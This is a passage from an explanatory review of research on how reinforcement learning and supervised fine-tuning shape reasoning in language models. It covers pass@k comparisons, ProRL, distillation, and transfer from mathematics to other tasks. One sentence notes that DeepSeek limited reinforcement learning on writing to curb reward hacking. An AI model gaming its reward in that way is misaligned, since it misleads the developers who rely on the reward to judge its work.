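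Sun and colleagues found a similar tendency in R1, a much larger reasoning model, when they examined its wrong answers about matrix rank on OMEGA. As the matrices grew, the share of R1's reasoning devoted to calculation fell from about 65% to under 40%, while the share devoted to guessing the final answer rose. The calculations it did make became more accurate, so arithmetic mistakes alone can't explain the errors.

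Pang and Wang's remedy was to make half of the practice problems ones with a single right answer. One such function reverses a string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. These problems are less similar to the tests, which ask for several answers, and they were not clearly harder. They hardly changed accuracy on ordinary problems but had a large effect on functions that change the length:

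| Practice problems | Answers using derivation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several possible answers | 48% | 6% |
| Half with a single answer | 92% | 25% |

Two repeat runs with different random seeds and training data gave similar results. Adding more functions with several possible answers did not help, so greater variety alone does not explain the improvement.

The change of strategy can't account for all of the improvement either. If guessing never worked, about one derivation in eight succeeded after the original training (6/48 = 0.125). At that rate, using derivation 92% of the time would give about 12% accuracy instead of 25%. The single-answer problems must also have made the derivations more reliable, although about three-quarters of the answers were still wrong.

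Training on more single-answer problems made the model use derivation more often but did not make it more accurate. When these problems made up three-quarters of the training mix, the model used derivation most often, but it made more mistakes and sometimes gave too few answers. In one case, it worked out the early steps, wrote that it would solve the others "similarly", and then gave two wrong answers.

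### Candidates removed at each step

Pang and Wang compare the strategies by how many candidate answers each step removes. There are 100,000 five-digit strings. If only one is correct, finding it takes log₂ 100,000, or 16.6, bits of information. Working out one digit leaves a tenth of the candidates and provides 3.3 bits, so five such steps are enough. Rejecting one complete guess leaves 99,999 candidates and provides about 0.00001 bits. In general, the number of steps T has to satisfy

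T log b ≥ log(|Y| / |Y*|)

Here |Y| is the number of candidates, |Y*| is the number of correct ones, and b is the largest factor by which one step can reduce the number of candidates. If the answer has ten digits instead of five, deriving it takes ten steps instead of five, but guessing it may take ten billion attempts instead of 100,000.

They also explain how a reward for the final answer can favor the better steps. At each point in a chain of thought, the model has some chance p of eventually succeeding. If a step raises that chance from 50% to 80%, it contributes 0.3. Over the whole chain, the contributions add up to the final reward R minus the initial chance:

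R − p₀ = Σₜ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)

GRPO reinforces the useless steps in a correct response along with the useful ones. But over many responses, useless steps appear in failures as well as successes, so their effects tend to cancel out. Steps that remove many candidates raise the chance of success, so on average training reinforces them. A lucky guess can also be rewarded, especially when a problem has many correct answers. When there is only one, guessing rarely works, so derivation has a clearer advantage.

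Two further experiments support this account. In one, Pang and Wang cut the limit on the model's answers from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000. In the other, they added constraints such as forbidding certain first digits. Both changes make guessing less effective and led to more derivation, but the even mix of problems still gave the best accuracy overall.

The account explains the collapse less well. It predicts which strategy training should reinforce, but a model that has learned derivation abandons it on longer problems, where guessing is least likely to work. A simple classifier could predict the original model's strategy better than chance from its internal activity at the start of the chain of thought. After the mixed training, such predictions became reliable only once the model had written out an analysis of the function. The original model may therefore choose a strategy too early, although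 it had already processed the function's code in the prompt by then.

### Evidence from one small model

Pang and Wang chose Qwen2.5-7B because the task was difficult for it but learnable. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 27.1% on ordinary problems after training, so little could have been learned from its failures on harder ones. They excluded the newer Qwen3-4B as too strong because it reached 97.8% after only 20 steps. They therefore leave open whether a stronger model would keep using derivation on the harder problems.

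One model is enough to show that a sound strategy on familiar problems does not always carry over to harder ones. The repeat runs make it unlikely that the collapse was an accident of one training run, and a second set of functions produced the same pattern. But because the model was chosen for showing the effect, we can't infer from it how common the effect is, or whether it occurs after training on many subjects.

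The evidence that the remedy helps outside these puzzles is also weak. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 35.1% before any of this training, 35.9% after the original version and 39.8% after the mixed one. The largest gains were on small exams, including two versions of the AIME with 30 problems each.

R1 gives another reason for caution, because it was trained on mathematics problems with definite final answers, much like the single-answer problems in the remedy, yet still turned to guessing on large matrices. The number of possible answers may matter. The rank of a ten-by-ten matrix is a whole number from 0 to 10, so a guess has a fair chance of being right, whereas a ten-digit string has ten billion possibilities.

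## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Reinforcement learning took Qwen3-4B-Instruct from never solving one family of Manufactoria problems to solving nearly all of them. Ordinary training on mathematics and code may do much less. According to a widely discussed hypothesis, reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give good answers that the base model could already produce. If so, the base model limits how far a reasoning model can generalize, because no amount of training would let it solve a problem that needs a method the base model never uses.

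The hypothesis that reinforcement learning adds no abilities the base model lacked can't be disproved if taken literally, because a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero and so could eventually write any proof. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore count a problem as accessible only if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds some threshold. In practice, researchers fix a number of attempts and look for at least one success. This can miss problems the model rarely solves. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about an 8% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

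### How a better model can score lower

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% and B in none. If attempts are independent, pass@k on a problem with success rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The test score is the average of pass@k over the two problems.

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
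|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does almost three times as well as the untrained model. From seven attempts on, the untrained model does better, because both models solve A nearly every time and differ only on B. The trained model might still be able to solve B. If its success rate on B had fallen to one in 10,000, it would have only a 2.5% chance of solving B in 256 attempts.

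### Crossing curves in real models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues repeatedly found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions when both were given enough attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) before and after GRPO training on GSM8K and MATH. On six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained models led with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

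Two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but their base models overtook them too. The curves were similar for programming and for problems with images, although those comparisons usually began with a model that already had some fine-tuning.

In a separate run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

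| Training steps | Practiced problems, pass@1 | Practiced problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps helped about equally on practiced and new problems and lowered pass@k only slightly at large k. The next 300 helped mainly on practiced problems, raising pass@1 by 16 points there but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points. The choice of algorithm mattered less. Pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7% across six algorithms, three of which scored very slightly above the base model.

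Results on individual problems show the same pattern as these averages. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, the model solved 23 problems before training and 20 afterwards, including one it had not solved before.

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model would plausibly have written the trained model's answers. They measured this by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text of T tokens:

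PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the problem and yₜ is the t-th token. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. On two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers.

That evidence is weak. It rests on only two problems, and perplexity averages over the whole text, so it can hide a decisive step that the base model would almost never take. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on one token that the base model picks once in 1,000 times. That token raises the perplexity by just 0.7%.

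### The contrast with distillation

Distillation gave a different result. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on R1's solutions, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however many attempts the models were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one, while reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do.

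The two kinds of training used different data, which could also explain the difference in results. For a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learning model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, and the fine-tuned model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-learning model 55.2%. Fine-tuning matched or raised the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, whereas reinforcement learning lowered it on four and raised it on the two AIME exams.

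These results don't show where the teacher's abilities came from. R1 owed much of its performance to reinforcement learning. If a student surpasses its own small base model, we can conclude that R1 had abilities the student lacked, but not whether R1 had surpassed its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

When k is large, a model can also get the right answer by luck. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The base model then had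 a correct chain for five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

What counts as correct is not always obvious. In one AIME problem, a town has 900 residents. Of these, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. The task is to find how many own all four, given that 437 residents own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three. The four ownership counts add up to 2,024. Subtracting 437 and twice 234 to remove the extra counts for those residents leaves 1,119, which is 219 more than 900. Each person who owns all four is counted three extra times, so the answer is a third of 219, or 73.

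Yue and colleagues print a chain from Qwen2.5-7B that reaches 73 as an example of correct reasoning by a base model. After several false starts it uses this method, but it adds the items up to 1,924 and takes 437 + 468 to be 805. Both sums are 100 too low, so the errors cancel. A lenient judge would accept the chain because the method is right, and a strict one would reject it. (The other chain they print, about filling a grid with digits, is sound.)

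Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such cases distort the comparison. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of that model trained by reinforcement learning. To assess the reasoning, they used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to judge each chain several times and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

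The base model again caught up by ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead by the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training cutoff. The base model soon solved the problems properly on two easier benchmarks, so training had little left to improve. Training brought no improvement on Minerva even by the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues think this is because the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

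They also give a reason why a reward for answers alone should favor good reasoning. Let a sound chain lead to the right answer with probability α and an unsound one with probability β, and let p be the share of sound chains. In a large group of attempts, GRPO then gives them these average advantages, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

Sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

Unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

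If sound chains reach the right answer with probability α = 0.9, unsound chains do so with probability β = 0.1, and a fifth of the chains are sound, then the average advantage is +1.46 for sound chains and −0.36 for unsound ones, so training makes sound chains more probable. The argument fails if a common mistake happens to give the right answer. Even where it holds, it shows only that sound chains become more frequent, which everyone in this dispute accepts.

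Luck therefore explains a good part of the crossing on AIME, but not all of the evidence. The curves also crossed in programming, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by accident. The judge may also have treated the models unequally. It assessed whether a chain was complete as well as accurate, and a base model with no training in writing out full solutions probably skips more steps. Reinforcement learning also does not remove bad reasoning. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier practice questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still relied on flawed steps.

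### Longer training

ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, was based on the idea that earlier models may not have trained long enough or on enough kinds of problem. NVIDIA researchers started with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was already a distilled reasoning model, and trained it on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. The second version trained for 3,000 steps. To keep the model trying new approaches, they penalized it for moving away from a reference model, replaced that reference from time to time, and let the probability of promising tokens rise faster than usual. They reported that the extra steps could expand what a model is able to solve, but that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and sometimes reversed.

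Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, then tested its models with far more attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 per question depending on the benchmark. They sorted the questions by whether the model solved them before training, afterwards, both or neither. For the second version, the counts were:

| Questions | Solved both times | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
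| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

Some of this turnover is chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, then even without further training, exactly one of two runs of 8,192 attempts will solve it 47% of the time. But chance should produce as many gains as losses, and there were 175 losses and 48 gains. Larger models changed less. Two with 14 billion parameters, trained with other recipes, gained 8 and 16 questions and lost 23 each.

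The effect of the first ProRL version varied by puzzle. On a hard graph-coloring task, training raised accuracy in one attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the starting and trained models both solved every problem, so training had only made success more reliable. On a task about counting animals' legs, accuracy in one attempt rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the trained one 30%. On three other tasks, including coloring graphs with 20 points, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. These three results are the study's best evidence that training enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

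In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) suggest a cause for the losses. Training that makes the sampled correct answers more probable must make other answers less probable, and those can include correct solutions that were not sampled. A solution with a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt is missing from 85% of groups of 16 attempts, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. They proved a version of this for a single update on single tokens, a much simpler case than a full chain of thought.

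Training the ProRL model further with 512 attempts per problem, after it had stopped improving, raised its average mathematics score from 61.7 to 63.0 in 174 hours. With the usual 16 attempts, the score was 62.0 after 134 hours, which the 512-attempt run had passed by hour 98. The plateau was therefore partly due to the training settings. However, the gain is small, and an average score can't show whether any problem became solvable for the first time.

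### Help from a teacher

Even with more attempts, the model never solves some problems, so it learns nothing from them under GRPO. Cai, Fang and colleagues addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026). In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of its ability. A stronger model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or beyond that limit, and they fine-tuned the weaker model on these solutions. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every attempt would fail.

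They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH. Training with the teacher raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the number of test problems unsolved in 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The models solved 226 of those 538 after training, so they also failed on 38 they had solved before.

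This is a poor test of reinforcement learning alone because the model was first fine-tuned on a teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues did not report results for a model with the same fine-tuning but no GRPO training, so we can't tell how much each stage contributed. A few dozen solutions are far fewer than R1's 800,000 distillation examples, but in principle they supply what is missing under the hypothesis, a method the model did not have.

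The starting scores are also strangely low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and only 16.7% in 256. Wen and colleagues had relied on this model to judge other models' AIME solutions, and an older, smaller distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, has scored 55.5% on the exam. Something in the test setup, perhaps a short limit on answer length, must have held the models back, and part of the improvement may come from adapting to it. The paper also gives conflicting pass@1 figures, such as 63.9% and 46.1% for the same trained Qwen model on MATH. For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning without a teacher raised pass@256 on all three tests and beat the new method on two.

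### What the base model had seen

Studies that find no new abilities mostly use school and contest mathematics or programming, which are common in pre-training data. Gains are more common on artificial tasks, such as the string functions with meaningless names or some of ProRL's puzzles. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested whether this difference explains the disagreement.

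The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. A problem might give the number of elephants in one valley, relate it to other quantities and ask for the total number of animals in a zoo. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations a problem required. They pre-trained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used GRPO to train them on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. A program checked every step as well as the answer, so lucky guesses did not count.

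| Operations in the test problem | Base model with 128 attempts | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Solved nearly all | Higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11 to 14 | Solved some | Higher pass@128 after practice on 11 to 14 operations |
| 15 to 20 | Solved almost none | Higher pass@128 after practice on 11 to 14 operations |

Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It worked best on problems just beyond the pre-training range, where the base model failed often but not always. The results resembled those of Yue and colleagues on familiar problems, and those of the researchers who had found new abilities on harder ones.

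Practice that only makes existing skills more reliable can let a model solve problems that were practically out of reach. Suppose a model performs each operation correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. It solves a 12-operation problem in 0.2% of attempts and an 18-operation problem in 0.01%, so it has about a 1% chance of solving the longer one at least once in 128 attempts. If practice on 12-operation problems raises its accuracy on each operation to 95%, it solves the longer problem in 40% of single attempts, without having learned any new operation. Whether this counts as a new ability depends largely on how "ability" is defined.

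A second experiment varied how much the base model saw of a setting during pre-training. The pre-training data included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all lengths. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model did not learn to solve the longer problems in that setting. At 1%, it did, even at 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Many of its correct solutions to the longer problems were structured quite differently from those in the first setting, so it was not just copying those solutions and changing the nouns.

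Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides studied problems of different difficulty. This explains the missing gains well. If pre-training already covers a subject thoroughly, then within 128 attempts the base model will solve most of the problems it can ever solve, and reinforcement learning can only help it solve them in fewer attempts. It explains the losses in the other studies less well, because having little to gain wouldn't make a model fail at problems it could solve before. A better explanation for those losses is that training on small groups of attempts neglects rare solutions.

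The experiments are also consistent with part of the hypothesis. The useful practice problems were ones the base model occasionally solved, and the model had to learn the simplest skills in pre-training. The model was also trained only on generated arithmetic problems, where a harder problem is a longer chain of the same operations, so the experiments can't show whether reinforcement learning would produce a different kind of method.

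### The proofs of 2026

The new proofs of 2026 do not settle the question, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how they trained the models behind them. The decisive ideas may have come from pre-training, supervised examples, reinforcement learning or some mixture, and in some cases also from the mathematicians who guided the work. To credit reinforcement learning, one would have to test the model from just before that stage on the same problem, with the same tools and a similar amount of computation.

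If base models limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, the proofs show that the limit for the largest models lies beyond problems mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The comparisons by Yue, Wu, Wen and their colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the gains and losses they counted are a poor guide to how far reinforcement learning can extend the abilities of a much larger model.

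## Transfer from mathematics and code to other subjects

Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check, so developers rely heavily on mathematics and code. People use the resulting models for many other tasks, such as writing letters or following detailed instructions. Researchers have observed that training on checkable problems can either improve or damage performance on these other tasks.

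### R1's scores outside mathematics

After reinforcement learning alone, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of AIME problems. But it followed every instruction in only 46.6% of prompts on IF-Eval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. It did even worse on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports scores for the later training stages, in which DeepSeek added examples to imitate and a wider range of tasks.

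| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1-Dev1 | R1-Dev2 | R1-Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |

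The largest gains mostly followed training on something close to what the benchmark measures. Training on a few thousand conversational examples raised the IF-Eval score by 25 points, while the next stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, added only 0.3. Aider-Polyglot rose by 19 points in that reinforcement-learning stage, which included programming, and by another 19 when DeepSeek added software-engineering examples. AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests, rose by 25 points in the last stage, when part of the reward came from a neural network that scored helpfulness.

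These scores don't show whether R1-Zero's training harmed its ability to follow instructions, because DeepSeek gives no comparable scores for the base model. The broader training reduced performance in science, where R1 scored four points lower than R1-Zero.

DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 was not a huge improvement on DeepSeek-V3 in software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning. No program can reliably grade writing, so for that DeepSeek relied on supervised examples from human annotators and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning to limit reward hacking.

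o1-preview was uneven in a similar way. The human trainers who compared its answers with GPT-4o's for OpenAI preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks.

### Changed rules in a card game and on a map

R1's training stages changed the data and the training method together, so comparing them can't separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods directly on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a conventional 2024 model that accepts text and images.

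In the card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. With a king, a 5, a 4 and a 2, for example, one solution was 10 + 4 + 5 × 2 in training and 13 + 5 + 4 + 2 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model learned to answer with compass directions such as "north" and then had to answer with turns such as "slightly left" in the test.

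Chu and colleagues first trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. They also tested the model on changed images, such as red cards after training on black ones.

| What changed in the test | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
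| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Type of direction, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Type of direction, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Color of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City (New York in training) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The fine-tuned model's near-zero scores with the new type of direction suggest it kept answering with compass points, which were no longer valid. The three scores for new cities equal 3, 2 and 14 out of 18, so that test was probably very small.

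The paper's title overstates the card-game result, where reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule by only 3.5 points, to 15%. The result also depended on how much fine-tuning came first. Every run without initial fine-tuning failed because the base model rambled instead of answering, and a run that began after too much fine-tuning couldn't restore accuracy under the new rule. More rounds of feedback during training also helped. A checker commented on each attempt, and the model could then try again. Training with up to ten checks per problem raised accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for one check.

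*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of fine-tuning's failure to generalize to prompts that never vary. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, the model can ignore the rule and still answer correctly, much as some of the letter-string models could ignore the second operation label. Varying the instructions during fine-tuning removed this shortcut, and the models then followed new instructions well. Adding chains of thought to the training examples also helped with harder problems, such as five-card hands. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

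### Training on mathematics alone

Card games and street maps are far from the tasks for which people use reasoning models. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and science, and on tasks that need little reasoning. They measured transfer with an index:

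TI = 100 × ΔR_other / ΔR_math

Here ΔR is the average relative gain over the base model on a group of benchmarks, so a rise from 10% to 15% counts as 0.5. The index was consistently higher for models trained by reinforcement learning than for fine-tuned models, whose index was often negative on tasks that need little reasoning.

Those models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy on correct solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B and trained the other with GRPO.

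| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IF-Eval (instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Both copies improved on science and planning, but the fine-tuned one got worse at programming, following instructions and conversation. Huan and colleagues compared the copies' replies to a request for a resignation email, looking for tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. They found 14 in the reinforcement-learning copy's reply and 158 in the fine-tuned copy's, including many instances of "Wait". The fine-tuned copy had apparently learned to deliberate even over a simple email, which may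 explain why it got worse at those tasks.

One would expect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to differ in this way, since only fine-tuning trains the model to imitate another model's text. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned a third copy on solutions without long chains of thought. Its next-token probabilities on IF-Eval moved about 15 times as far from the base model's as those of the reinforcement-learning copy did.

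The index exaggerates gains from a low starting score. Across the four tasks that need little reasoning, CoQA alone accounts for almost nine-tenths of the relative gain made by the copy trained with reinforcement learning, because that copy's CoQA score nearly tripled from 10%. Its IF-Eval score rose by less than one point.

### Longer fine-tuning

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fine-tuning half of this comparison and also found weak transfer after one pass through the data. When training continued to eight passes, accuracy on other subjects first fell, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Answers were longest around the low point, when the model often pursued unproductive ideas, and became shorter as accuracy recovered.

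The final scores for Qwen3-14B-Base depended heavily on the kind of example. Each set contained about 20,000.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long chains of thought | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the thinking | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
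| Countdown puzzles with long chains of thought | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

Training on solutions to Countdown, a number puzzle, improved results in contest mathematics, programming and science, even though the solutions contain plenty of trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge. The model seems to have learned habits such as checking a step and going back when an approach fails, and to have used them with knowledge it already had. A weaker base model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained much less from the same training, rising only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME. Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or nothing even from the mathematics examples.

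Training repeatedly on the same examples also helped. With the number and size of training steps fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. But 16 passes at a high learning rate that never decreased eventually lowered accuracy in both mathematics and other subjects.

Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, and fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They don't claim that fine-tuning is generally better, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO's results depend on how the reward is designed.

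### Matching the number of attempts

In most comparisons, reinforcement learning also gets more text to learn from than fine-tuning does. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 benchmarks of general reasoning. The model wrote eight attempts per problem during reinforcement learning, whereas ordinary fine-tuning used one correct solution per problem. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

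Fine-tuning caught up with reinforcement learning when it used as many attempts, about 138,000. About 98,000 of these had wrong final answers, but Hou and colleagues think they still contained useful steps. The best fine-tuning set took 90% of its attempts from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and it produced better general reasoning than reinforcement learning did. Imitation can therefore generalize well, but most of the imitated attempts came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so this experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary.

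Hou and colleagues think that training on more attempts helps because they include rarer methods. A language model sorted the methods in the solutions into 138 kinds. Models trained on more attempts used the rare methods more often in other subjects and answered more questions with them. Hou and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified one-layer network with K valid methods for each question, fine-tuning carries over to any method that makes up at least 1/log K of the examples. For methods that make up no more than 1/K, the fine-tuned network is right at most half the time.

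In the same theory, reinforcement learning picks up every method equally. This conflicts with evidence that real training on small groups of attempts loses rare solutions. The proof avoids this loss by assuming that the network learns from the exact average reward instead of a sample of attempts.

Part of the gap between the methods may come from how the models format their answers. After fine-tuning on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below what guessing would score on this multiple-choice test with up to ten options. The model presumably wrote answers that the grading program couldn't read. Huan and colleagues' fine-tuned model likewise scored 2.3% on HaluEval, a test of truthfulness, while Ren and colleagues measured 72.8% after similar training of the same base model. Such low scores are weak evidence about whether a model can reason in other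 subjects.

### Teachers with different habits

Fine-tuned models also reproduce reasoning patterns from the model that generated their training examples. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems from two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated R1) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They used the same problems for both teachers and kept only solutions with correct answers. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

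| Student | R1 as teacher | gpt-oss as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |

The student models nevertheless predicted R1's text better. Their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its examples, was between 0.2 and 0.3 for R1's solutions and about 0.6 for gpt-oss's. R1's solutions contain more tokens that are nearly certain from context, and learning to predict those teaches a student little about reasoning.

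The teachers also organize their reasoning differently. R1 often switches to another idea before developing the last one very far, while gpt-oss tends to pursue one line of deduction. Students learned these patterns, and those trained on R1's reasoning often got stuck exploring alternatives. Training for longer or allowing answers of up to 96,000 tokens did not close the gap.

Two interventions support this explanation. When Li and colleagues randomly deleted steps from the solutions, students trained on gpt-oss's solutions became much worse, but those trained on R1's hardly changed, as expected if many of R1's steps were redundant. Removing the R1 solutions that branched most often raised students' average accuracy by up to 3.6 points, despite leaving fewer examples. All the tests were in mathematics, so the explanation covers new problems in a familiar subject. Whether the same reasoning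 patterns matter in other subjects remains open, but they could be one reason for the uneven results of the models that DeepSeek distilled from the original R1.

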